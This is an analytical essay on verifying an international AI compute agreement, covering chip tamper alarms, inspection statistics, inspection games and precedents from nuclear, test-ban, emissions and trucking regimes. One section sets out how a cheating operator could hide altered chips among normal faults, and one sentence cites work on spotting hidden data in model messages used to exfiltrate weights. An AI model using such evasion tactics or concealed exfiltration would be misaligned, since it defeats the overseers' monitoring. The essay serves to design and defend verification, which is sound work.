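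### Faults that come in groups

Real faults are not independent. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the reliability of AI clusters, separates random failures from systematic ones caused by manufacturing problems, ageing or software settings. It cites earlier work in which a small proportion of servers accounted for most of the systematic failures. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) classifies 46% of the faults recorded in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs as software problems and 13% as problems with the building or its environment. A software bug or a broken cooling unit can affect many chips at once.

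When alarms come in groups, the average count stays the same but the count varies much more. If every innocent fault set off alarms on all eight GPUs in a server, an average of 100 alarms would come from only 12 or 13 faults, and the standard deviation would be about 28. An extra 45 alarms would then no longer stand out.

| | Independent faults | Clustered faults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the monthly count | 10 | 30 |
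| Honest fleet reaches 130 alarms | 0.2% of months | 16% of months |
| Fleet with 50 altered chips reaches 130 alarms | 94% of months | 70% of months |
| Probability of interference after 130 alarms or more | About 80% | About 4% |

An honest operator would now cross the threshold about twice a year. Raising the threshold to 186 would cut false alarms back to 0.2% of months, but would catch the cheating operator in only 9% of months. These figures assume that the clustered counts follow a normal distribution. The real counts would probably have a longer tail, because one faulty firmware release can set off alarms on thousands of chips in a day.

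The verifier's prior suspicion also matters more when the evidence is weak. If a government thought its rival was 20% likely to be cheating, a clustered month with 130 alarms would raise that estimate to just over 50%. If it started at 1%, the same month would raise the estimate to only 4%. So the parties could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the operator was probably cheating.

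Counting incidents instead of chips recovers some of the lost sensitivity. If innocent alarms always came eight at a time, the verifier could expect 12 or 13 incidents a month, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Fifty altered chips scattered across 50 servers would add 45 incidents, which would be easy to detect. But an operator who altered every chip in six servers would add only six incidents.

### Many altered chips that rarely raise an alarm

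Now suppose that the operator interferes more skilfully. It alters 1,000 chips, each with only a 5% chance of raising an alarm in a month, and the other assumptions stay the same. The expected number of alarms is 149, with 99 from the 99,000 untouched chips and 50 from the altered ones. After a single alarm, the chance of tampering is now 0.5%. If faults are independent, the count would cross the threshold of 130 about as often as before. If they are clustered, it would again fall within normal variation.

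The two cases look almost identical to the verifier, but the second is much more serious. Fifty H100s would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while 1,000 would need about 116 days. Replacing every chip that raised an alarm would remove 45 of the 50 altered chips in the first case, but only 50 of the 1,000 in the second.

Adding up several months helps against both. Over a year, the skilful operator would cause about 590 extra alarms. If one month's faults don't carry over into the next, the standard deviation of a clustered annual total would be about 104, so the excess would be more than five standard deviations and hard to attribute to chance.

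However, more data cannot correct a wrong base rate. If honest chips raised alarms at a rate of 0.149% a month, an honest fleet would produce the same annual total. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) reports a similar limit in checks on AI workflows whose output naturally varies. Checkers caught 3 of 29 fabricated answers with one repeat run and 2 of 29 with five. The extra runs did not help because the missed fabrications lay within the permitted variation.

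### Evidence beyond the count

When and where alarms occur can be more informative than how many there are. The example fleet has three or four innocent alarms a day, so 45 on one day must have a common cause, such as a cooling failure, a software update or deliberate interference. The verifier can check the first two against temperature records and the operator's update log.

Sensor readings from before an alarm help here, as they do with enclosures. In the ByteDance data, GPUs repeatedly showed unusual temperature, power draw and traffic with other chips before they failed to replace a faulty part of their memory. Such readings are stronger evidence when the operator doesn't control the sensor.

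The location of alarms can also suggest whether they share a cause. If the fleet sat in racks of 72 chips and faults were independent, three or more alarms in one rack would happen by chance about once a year somewhere in the fleet. Forty-five in one rack would need an explanation other than chance, though often an innocent one such as heat. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) models GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer using both the physical distance between chips and their connections in the network. Physical neighbours share warm air, while neighbours in the network may share a job. A verifier could use the same distinction, because alarms that follow network connections across several rooms are hard to attribute to heat.

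A hidden training run needs its chips to work at the same time, so the verifier should also check whether alarms coincide with periods of heavy computing. But chips that no one has tampered with also fail more often under heavy load. If a project that uses 5% of the fleet has 30 alarms in a month instead of the expected five, the verifier should compare it with other projects whose declared workloads are equally heavy. If those projects have about five alarms each, load alone does not explain the 30.

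Agreement between independent monitors adds the most evidence. Suppose that the enclosure and a separate power monitor each raise an alarm on 0.1% of untouched chips a month and on 90% of altered ones. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same chip about once in a million chip-months. A chip that set off both monitors would then have an 80% chance of having been tampered with, compared with 0.45% for one alarm. But if a shared cause such as a voltage dip set off both monitors in 5% of false alarms, that 80% would fall to about 7%.

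This is a good reason to choose monitors whose failures have different causes. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. These can also be wrong, but a hardware fault such as a failed fan doesn't make an engineer more likely to report a secret project.

A verifier that checks enough patterns will eventually find one that looks suspicious, even in an honest fleet. If an honest rack fails a test in 0.2% of months, a verifier testing 1,000 honest racks will see about two failures a month. The parties should therefore agree in advance which patterns to test. If the verifier notices a pattern they did not agree on, it should check whether the pattern continues in the next month's data before treating it as evidence.

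### Random inspections

Random inspections don't depend on alarms, so they are most useful against skilful interference. The formula for sampling log records, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, also approximates the chance that *k* random inspections include at least one altered chip, where *p* is now the share of altered chips. The approximation is close as long as the sample is a small part of the fleet.

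| Altered chips | Share of altered chips that inspectors recognise | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | About 4,500 |
| 1,000 | All | About 230 |
| 1,000 | 5% | About 4,600 |

Small violations take many inspections to find, and so do large ones if the inspectors seldom recognise the alteration. The chance that a sample includes an altered chip depends much more on the share of chips altered than on the size of the fleet. According to the table of probabilities in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a sample of ten has a 67% chance of including a bad item when 10 in 100 are bad, and a 65% chance when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

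Shavit extends the formula to training runs by including the chance that a chip has recorded a snapshot. With 100,000 H100s, catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, would take 24,300 inspections a year. A run 400 times as large would take only 60, because it needs many more chips. Several operators could defeat this by each lending a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit proposes treating all operators as one fleet. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

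These calculations assume that finding one altered chip is enough to prove tampering. If a suspicious finding might be innocent, the verifier needs several. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calculates how many of a model's messages a verifier has to check if 1% of them contain hidden data. The verifier has to check 460 to be 99% sure of finding at least one such message, and 12,460 to be 99% sure of finding at least 100.

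Alarms can make inspections far more efficient. In the original example, 45 of the 145 chips with alarms are altered. Inspectors who examined ten of the 145 at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one altered chip if they recognised every alteration, and about 81% if they recognised half. The result is nearly the same for the 1,000 skilfully altered chips, and it doesn't depend on whether the number of alarms crossed a threshold. When faults are clustered, ten inspections a month would therefore reveal more than a monthly count of alarms. The inspections work only if the operator has to keep every chip that raised an alarm until the inspectors have chosen which to examine.

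The operator must not be able to predict that choice. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks on AI services, points out that a cheater who doesn't know which parts will be checked must either leave everything alone or risk being caught. The verifier shouldn't control the choice by itself either, since it could use inspections to visit the projects it was most curious about. Instead, each side can pick a secret random number and give the other its hash. Once both have done so, they reveal the numbers, and the sum determines which chips the inspectors examine. A side that refuses to reveal its number after seeing the other's should lose its say in that draw.

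### How an operator can hide among normal faults

An operator who knows the threshold can stay under it. With clustered faults and a threshold of 130, altering 15 chips would add about 14 alarms a month, less than half a standard deviation. The operator also sees its own alarms before the verifier has counted them, so it can use altered chips in months with few innocent faults and stop when there are many. The verifier would make this harder by keeping running totals over a year and by counting over periods whose dates the operator doesn't know.

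A careful operator would also choose chips whose alarms attract little attention. If a few servers cause most of the failures, the operator can put altered chips in those servers. It can also spread them across production lots and time its interference to follow firmware updates, when the verifier expects more alarms. So the verifier should inspect a few chips whose alarms have obvious innocent explanations, as well as those whose alarms are puzzling.

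The operator can also inflate the base rate. During a trial period, it could run chips too hot, postpone maintenance and let technicians handle seals carelessly. If this raised the measured rate from 0.1% to 0.145%, 145 alarms a month would look normal once the agreement began. The operator could then return to good maintenance and alter chips until alarms rose back to 145 a month.

The operator could also dilute the evidence by raising the rate of harmless alarms later. If it caused 400 more alarms on untouched chips, only 45 of 545 alarms would come from altered ones, and ten inspections would have a 58% chance of finding an altered chip instead of 98%. A sudden rise would attract attention, but a slow one might look like ageing. Baker and colleagues note that focused investigations burden the operator, giving it a reason to prevent innocent problems. That incentive is weak if the operator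 has something valuable to hide.

The verifier can also distort the estimate. If its list of reference values lacked one legitimate firmware version and it rejected 0.05% of healthy chips as a result, it would add 50 false alarms a month, slightly more than the 50 altered chips would in the example. A verifier who wanted a pretext could omit the version on purpose. Comparing operators would reveal many such errors, because a bad reference list should affect all of them. The parties could also keep control chips at a neutral site and run the same checks on them. With 5,000 control chips, though, they would expect only five alarms a month, so it could take about a year to notice a rate 45% too high.

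### Choosing the false-alarm rate

Unlike the data in ordinary statistics, an inspected party can react to the test. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) therefore treats inspection as a statistical test extended by game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works this out for arms control. Let α be the probability that the inspector wrongly accuses an honest state, and β the probability that a violation goes unnoticed. The state loses *b* if the inspector catches it, gains *d* if it cheats unnoticed and loses *f* if it is wrongly accused. If the inspector always checks, the state does better by complying when:

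1 − β > (*d* + *f*α) / (*b* + *d*)

The left side is the chance of detection. The inspector must raise it as the gain from cheating grows, and as false accusations become more frequent or more damaging, because both make honesty less attractive.

The example fleet shows how demanding this can be. Suppose a false accusation harms the operator one-twentieth as much as being caught would, and the verifier accuses the operator whenever the monthly count crosses the threshold.

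| Gain from cheating unnoticed, compared with the cost of being caught | Detection chance needed | Honest months with a false accusation, independent faults | Honest months with a false accusation, clustered faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | Practically none | 2.7% |
| Equal | 50% | Practically none | 6.7% |
| Five times | 84% | 0.05% | 30% |

If faults cluster and a violation is very profitable, the verifier would have to accuse an honest operator almost one month in three. The parties would then need inspections or a second monitor instead of a lower threshold. When the count crosses the threshold, the verifier need not make a public accusation at once.

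Avenhaus also finds that a state has no reason to comply all the time if the inspector is free to skip inspections. If the state always complied, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would stop inspecting, and the state could then cheat safely. This problem disappears if the inspector commits to inspecting and credibly announces its false-alarm rate in advance. Its best choice is then the lowest rate that still deters cheating. This is a reason to write the rate into the text of an AI agreement. The parties can still keep the dates and places of particular checks secret.

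Statisticians often set the false-alarm rate at 1% or 5% by convention. In the clustered example, a 1% rate would put the threshold at 170 alarms, and the verifier would notice 50 altered chips in only about 20% of months. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) argues that the rate should depend on what both sides stand to gain and lose. One of its examples has a single inspection during a fixed period, and the profit from cheating rises while the penalty stays the same. At the lowest profit, any rate above a certain level deters the operator. At a higher profit, only a middle range of rates does, because an operator who expects frequent false alarms gains less by being honest. At the highest profit, no rate deters the operator.

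Avenhaus and Krieger add that nobody has applied this method in practice, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs. Governments are unlikely to reveal what a secret model would be worth to them. Even so, rough estimates of the payoffs would show whether a proposed threshold could deter a violation.

### Measuring base rates before an agreement starts

The parties could run the mechanisms on working fleets for a trial period in which alarms had no consequences. An operator would gain little by hiding work while nothing was forbidden, so nearly all alarms would be innocent, except any that the operator caused to inflate the false-alarm rate. Inspectors could look for these deliberate alarms by examining a random sample of the chips that raised alarms. The trial should include several operators on each side, and the threshold should not depend on any one operator's figures.

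For each alarm, the operator would record the time, location, production lot, firmware version, temperature and workload, and later the cause, if anyone found it. The parties need to know how alarms cluster as well as how many there are, because the conclusion in the example changes when the standard deviation rises from 10 to 30.

A trial would take longer than the simple formula suggests. If faults were independent, the parties would need about 100 alarms to estimate the rate to within 20%, which the example fleet would produce in a month. If the monthly count has a standard deviation of 30, they would need about nine times as many alarms, which would take nine months. An estimate to within 10% would take about three years. Even then, the trial might miss the rarest and largest incidents, such as a firmware release that triggers alarms on half the fleet.

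Existing records of hardware errors can provide only a starting point, because a seal or a tamper sensor has its own ways of failing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of error data from Delta, a large computing system with several types of Nvidia GPU. It reports that GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU's hardware, contrary to common belief. Experts' guesses about which parts fail could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

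Chips also change faster than the parties can measure their base rates. If a new generation went into service every year or two, a three-year trial would produce an exact base rate for chips that operators were already replacing. The parties could start each generation with a high alarm threshold and lower it as data accumulated, but they would then supervise the newest and fastest chips least closely during their first year.

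## What existing monitoring regimes do when equipment fails

In the first years of an AI agreement, the verifier would have poor base rates and would never explain some signals. Inspectors and regulators in other fields have had the same difficulty for decades. Some monitor rival states that dispute their findings. Others regulate domestic companies and have written rules under which the cause of a failure matters much less.

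### Nuclear safeguards without proof of diversion

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. The IAEA published the standard terms as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 30, the inspectors' technical conclusion must state how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. The inspectors don't have to explain where the material went. Under paragraph 28, the aim of safeguards is the timely detection of diversion to nuclear weapons or "for purposes unknown".

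Paragraph 19 applies the same approach to the political decision, made by the 35 member states on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board may act if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", and it doesn't have to prove that the state diverted anything or meant to. It can report the matter to the UN Security Council and, in some cases, suspend assistance or the state's rights as a member. Before it acts, the Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

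Most disputes about a safeguards agreement can go to arbitration, but paragraph 22 excludes the Board's findings under paragraph 19. Paragraph 18 also lets the Board demand urgent action from a state during a dispute. A state therefore cannot use legal proceedings to postpone a finding, though it can take a very long time to answer questions.

Iran's case shows how long this process can take. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that the Agency could not verify the absence of diversion. The main grounds were undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites, and Iran's failure to give technically credible explanations for uranium particles inspectors had found. The Board had already passed five resolutions since June 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate. Even then, it put off deciding when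 to report to the Security Council and what the report would contain. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board adopted the resolution.

The Board made a separate finding of non-compliance in the same resolution. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* treats paragraph 19 and the IAEA's Statute as two routes to such a finding. But the governing documents use different terms, which has led to debate about what the non-compliance provisions mean, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP 2022). An AI agreement with a similar clause should specify whether an inability to verify counts as a violation or only justifies further steps.

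### The missing recording at Karaj

An earlier dispute with Iran involved a broken instrument, though the Board's 2025 finding did not rest on broken equipment. The IAEA described the dispute in a series of reports titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It stopped the additional monitoring in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States had withdrawn from the deal. The IAEA and Iran then agreed that, for the time being, the IAEA's cameras would keep recording but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. The IAEA would receive them only if Iran returned to the deal.

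Four of these cameras monitored a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. On 23 June 2021, the day before the compromise was due to expire, an apparent attack damaged the workshop, and Iran blamed Israel.

Iran removed all four cameras. On 9 July and again on 12 August, the IAEA asked to see them, and its inspectors saw them on 4 September, 73 days after the incident. One camera was destroyed, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and put them under seal without examining them. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, and in November the IAEA noted that the remains did not include even fragments of them.

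An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the camera's memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). When asked whether the unit could have vanished in the attack, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied, "We have doubts about that" (AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*, 2021). An explosion that wrecks a camera could also destroy its memory, though it would probably leave some fragments. Iran had kept the remains for ten weeks, so an outsider could not tell whether the explosion had left no fragments or someone had removed them. Under the custody rule that Brotz describes, the remains would have counted as Iran's.

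Iran also announced that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used the Agency's cameras, and it asked the Agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that it could examine them. Grossi rejected the idea that the attackers had used them. The cameras are commercial products, and the Agency checks them on delivery and tracks them from then on. He offered to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with Agency inspectors present.

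Meanwhile the workshop had no cameras. On 12 September, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the monitoring equipment. The IAEA reported that they did so everywhere except at Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September. Iran argued that the agreement had never covered Karaj, but the IAEA replied that the agreement had not excluded any location. Iran refused two more requests in October, and by then there were reports that the workshop was operating again, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (2021).

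On 15 December the two sides agreed on access but did not settle the cause. Under terms the IAEA published that day, Iranian officials would examine a sample camera in the presence of inspectors, and the Agency would install new cameras by the end of the month. Grossi said that other countries also routinely check new cameras before installation (Iran International, 2021). The agreement did not address the missing footage, according to Business Recorder.

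This was a sensible compromise, because each side dropped a demand it couldn't enforce and monitoring resumed. But it came after a gap of about six months. In January 2022, Iran moved the production to Esfahan, so inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and set up cameras at the new site, as the IAEA reported in March. By June, the IAEA had concluded that it could not rule out production at the Karaj workshop during the gap. It could no longer fully reconstruct how many rotor tubes and bellows Iran had made since February 2021, though it could still check Iran's future declarations against its other information.

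Iran then announced that it would remove the monitoring equipment that went beyond its safeguards agreement, including 27 cameras. Grossi estimated that the Agency could tolerate an interruption of three to four weeks at most. After that, it would need much stricter measures to confirm that Iran's declarations were consistent.

Paragraph 19 was of little help with the gap because it concerns the diversion of nuclear material, while the cameras monitored centrifuge parts under a deal that Iran regarded as voluntary. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this legal weakness by making every monitoring device part of the legal obligation. There was also a technical weakness, because the only copy of the recording was inside the camera. If a usage log's hashes were sent off-site every few minutes, they would survive the destruction of the device.

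### Silent stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, collects data from a worldwide network of sensors. Some of its stations sample the air for radioactive particles, or radionuclides. Each station sends its data to Vienna, but the host country operates it, as The Fiji Times explained. The treaty has not come into force because several countries have not ratified it, so the network has run for years without the treaty's full legal powers.

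On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019) reports that US President Donald Trump suggested Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, while the pro-Kremlin newspaper Izvestia wrote that it was an advanced booster. On 10 August, the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. The Moscow Times also reported that, in a simulation posted online by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, particles from the explosion would probably have reached both stations just after they stopped. Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August.

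Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". However, Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out that the stations belong to the Russian Defence Ministry, which had also carried out the test. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's propulsion system, which he said was no legitimate reason to cut off the data. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without sending the data.

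The timing looked suspicious, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considered how likely such a coincidence was. As an illustration, if each station broke down once a year on a random day, the chance that both Dubna and Kirov would break down on one particular day would be 1/365 × 1/365, or about one in 133,000. But this assumes independent faults, and the Russian explanation was a network problem, which could have affected both stations at once. As with alarms in a fleet of chips, the coincidence is strong evidence that the failures had a common cause but weaker evidence of what that cause was.

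The outage at Bilibino makes the pattern harder to interpret. The station is in the far east of Siberia, outside the area the simulated plume reached, so Russia had no obvious reason to silence it. This could have been a network fault, or the operator could have switched off an extra station to make the outages look like one.

The CTBTO had few ways to find out why the stations had gone silent. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reported that it immediately contacted the operators of the two nearest stations. Zerbo publicly described the problem as technical, published the simulation and promised member states all the data that had arrived. The organisation could not send inspectors, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force and only to establish whether a nuclear explosion has taken place, and Nyonoksa was not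 a nuclear test. The South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline* reported that Russia insisted it had no obligation to share radiation data.

By 20 August, the CTBTO had announced that two Russian stations were working again, but it did not comment on the other two, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). Despite the silence, outsiders already knew that radiation had risen in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, and by 26 August the University of Vienna (2019) was discussing reports of fission isotopes that pointed to a reactor accident.

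If Pellegrino was right that the stations kept recording, their stored data also offered a way to test the Russian explanation. A network fault stops transmission but leaves the record intact, so an honest operator can hand over the complete data once the connection returns. A broken connection would not explain a failure to produce that data. For AI chips, a signed hash chain would make this test much stronger.

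### Power plants and the price of missing data

US regulators have a way to deal with silent instruments that doesn't depend on the cause. Under federal emissions-trading programmes, a power plant must hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Monitors in the chimney measure the concentration every hour. If an hour without data counted as zero, plants would profit from broken monitors, so the plant has to fill each gap with a substitute value. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out the values for sulphur dioxide as follows:

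| Monitor availability | Length of outage | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours, or the average if that is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the previous 720 valid hours, or the average if that is higher |
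| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the previous 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The 90th percentile is the value that only a tenth of the recorded hours exceeded. Availability is the share of the plant's operating hours, normally over the last 8,760, in which the monitor produced valid data. For oxygen, the rule substitutes low values instead of high ones, because a low reading makes the calculated emissions higher.

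In a hypothetical example, a plant's monitor reads 400 parts per million (ppm) before and after an outage, with a 90th percentile of 500 and a maximum potential of 2,000. If the monitor's availability is above 95%, a 24-hour outage counts as 24 × 400 = 9,600 ppm-hours, and a 25-hour outage counts as 25 × 500 = 12,500. If its availability is below 80%, the 25-hour outage counts as 25 × 2,000 = 50,000. The result is the same whether the operator blames a lightning strike or a careless technician.

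Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a plant can avoid substitute values by using a certified backup monitor. It may also use lower substitute values if it can show that its pollution controls were working properly during the outage. In both cases, the operator has to supply evidence beyond an explanation of why the main monitor failed.

The rule makes long and frequent outages expensive, but short ones cost little. A plant can lose up to 438 hours of monitoring data a year, or about 18 days, and still have 95% availability. If it switched off its monitor for ten hours while running without its pollution controls, the substitute would be the average of two clean hours. The rule alone would not stop this, but US law separately makes it a crime to tamper with a required monitor. Investigators still need to establish the cause when they suspect fraud, but regulators can calculate the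 plant's emissions without waiting for them.

### Truck logs and repair deadlines

US rules also limit how long truck drivers may drive. Most drivers must use an electronic logging device, connected to the engine, that records their hours. *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022), from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), explains what happens when a device fails.

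Each device must monitor itself and distinguish minor inconsistencies, which a driver can usually resolve by following instructions, from malfunctions, which the trucking company must correct. The thresholds for a malfunction are specific:

| Function | When a fault counts as a malfunction |
|---|---|
| Power | The device was off for 30 minutes or more of driving in 24 hours |
| Engine connection | The device lost required engine data for more than 30 minutes in 24 hours |
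| Clock | The device's time is more than 10 minutes wrong |
| Data transfer | Three more checks in a row fail to confirm that the transfer works |

A driver must report a malfunction to the company within 24 hours, and the company then has eight days to repair or replace the device. If the device can't record hours accurately, the driver keeps a log on paper or in another system until the company has fixed it. A company that needs longer must apply within five days of the driver's report, giving the device's serial number, the date and place of the malfunction, and what it has done to fix the problem.

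The rule sets a deadline for repair and makes someone responsible for meeting it, but doesn't require anyone to establish why the device failed. If the device starts working again after the driver has reconstructed the missing hours by hand, the driver must still show inspectors both the reconstructed record and the electronic one. This is useful because an inspector can compare the two and may find contradictions if the driver invented the missing hours.

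Paper logs are a weak fallback because drivers write them and may gain by understating their hours. The eight-day limit also applies to each malfunction separately, so a company whose devices kept failing could spend much of the year on paper unless an inspector noticed the pattern. A short deadline works best together with a count of how often each operator's equipment fails.

### Which rules would carry over to AI chips

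The regimes differ in whether another measurement can replace the missing one and in who can enforce the result.

| Regime | What could replace the missing data | Who could enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, Karaj | Only consistency with other information | The IAEA's Board, but mainly for nuclear material |
| Test-ban network | Data from other stations, and the backlog | Nobody |
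| Power-plant monitors | A backup monitor or a calculated value | A national regulator and the courts |
| Truck logs | The driver's own record | A national regulator and roadside inspectors |

A verifier could calculate a substitute value for missing chip data because a chip has a maximum speed. At the speed that Shavit assumes for an H100, the chip could do at most 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in a missing hour. But assuming the worst case would be much harsher on a large fleet of chips than on a power plant. By the earlier estimate, a fleet of 100,000 H100s could compute about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a month in the time it loses to recovery after failures. If the verifier counted all that time as undeclared training, an honest operator would appear to exceed the EU's threshold every two weeks. To use substitution, the verifier would therefore need other evidence, such as power readings,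 to lower the estimate.

Substitution also provides only an amount. One ton of sulphur dioxide is as harmful as another, so a plausible number can replace the missing reading. An agreement that capped total compute could use the same method, but one that prohibited a certain kind of training could not, because the verifier could not tell from any number what the chip had been doing.

The operator's own transcript could replace a broken usage log, as a paper log replaces a truck's electronic one. Inspectors could rerun the computations in the transcript, but without logged hashes they could not confirm that the chip had done them during the gap. The CTBTO could look for the Nyonoksa plume at stations in other countries, but a verifier has few instruments outside the data centre that can detect anything about a calculation.

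Both US rules also depend on an authority that can penalise a plant or a trucking company, and rival states would have no comparable authority above them. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement comes closest, but that agreement is for states without nuclear weapons, and the Board's reports go to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself. Substitution could still work as bookkeeping if both governments agreed on the formula beforehand and calculated each other's totals from the same data. But a government that disliked the result could reject it, and the other side's remedy would be to suspend its own obligations.

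The biggest obstacle is speed. The table shows how much computation H100s could do at full speed during delays as long as those that other regimes have allowed or had.

| Delay | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, the longest emissions outage filled with an average | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 8 days, the repair deadline for truck logs | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
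| 3–4 weeks, the longest interruption Grossi thought tolerable | About 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 73 days, the wait to see the Karaj cameras | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

In the nuclear case, the physical steps to a weapon provide some protection against delay. Iran would have had to assemble any undeclared rotor tubes into centrifuges, install them and enrich uranium before it could build a weapon, and each step would have given inspectors or intelligence agencies another chance to notice. By contrast, an operator who finishes training a prohibited model can copy it out of the building the same day, and inspectors cannot undo that later.

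A long repair delay is dangerous only if many chips are unmonitored at once. A single H100 would need about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so an eight-day repair deadline would do no harm if only one chip were unmonitored. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s were unmonitored, eight days would be enough for a training run seven times the threshold.

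## Rules for signals whose cause stays unknown

Rival states have no authority above them and little time to argue, so they have to agree in advance what will happen when nobody can explain a signal. Six rules are possible, and the parties could combine several of them. Each rule has to cope with an operator that cheats secretly, an honest operator whose hardware is faulty, and a verifier that wants a pretext for leaving the agreement or a closer look at its rival's data centres.

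| Rule | Covert cheater | Honest operator with bad hardware | Verifier with an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unexplained signal is a violation | Has to avoid every alarm | Violates the agreement every month | Only has to wait for a fault |
| No signal is a violation without proof of intent | Pleads malfunction | Is safe | Gets no pretext |
| The operator must restore assurance by a deadline | Keeps whatever it computed before the deadline | Pays for repairs but faces no accusation | Can cause faults to keep a rival's chips idle |
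| Fault budget | Can cheat a little each year | Is safe unless a whole batch fails | Can cause faults to use up the budget |
| Escalating disclosure | Risks exposure at each step | Gives up some secrets | Can cause faults to learn secrets |
| Adverse inference from lost evidence | Gains little by destroying records | May suffer for a failed disk | Can destroy records within its reach |

### How an accepted excuse weakens deterrence

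*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the idea of a covert adversary for cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. Aumann and Lindell rate such a protocol by its deterrence factor, ε, a number between 0 and 1. If a cheating strategy would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties catch the cheater with probability at least ε × *p*. A higher factor takes more computation. In their main protocol, raising ε from one-half to about nine-tenths requires preparing ten copies of an encrypted circuit instead of three.

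Whether a given chance of detection is high enough depends on the stakes. A covert adversary will comply if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose an operator gains 4 units from cheating and loses 10 if penalized, and the verifier detects 90% of violations. The expected penalty is 9, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the verifier accepts malfunction as the explanation for 80% of the violations it detects, only 18% of violations lead to a penalty. The expected penalty falls to 1.8, which is less than the gain from cheating. To deter the operator again, the verifier would have to raise the penalty above about 22 or accept malfunction as the explanation for less than about 56% of detected violations.

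Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that it practically never identifies an honest party as a cheater. Otherwise, they write, a cheater who is caught could "just claim that it is due to a protocol anomaly". A cryptographic protocol can meet this standard, but a fleet of AI chips cannot, because untouched chips fail checks every day.

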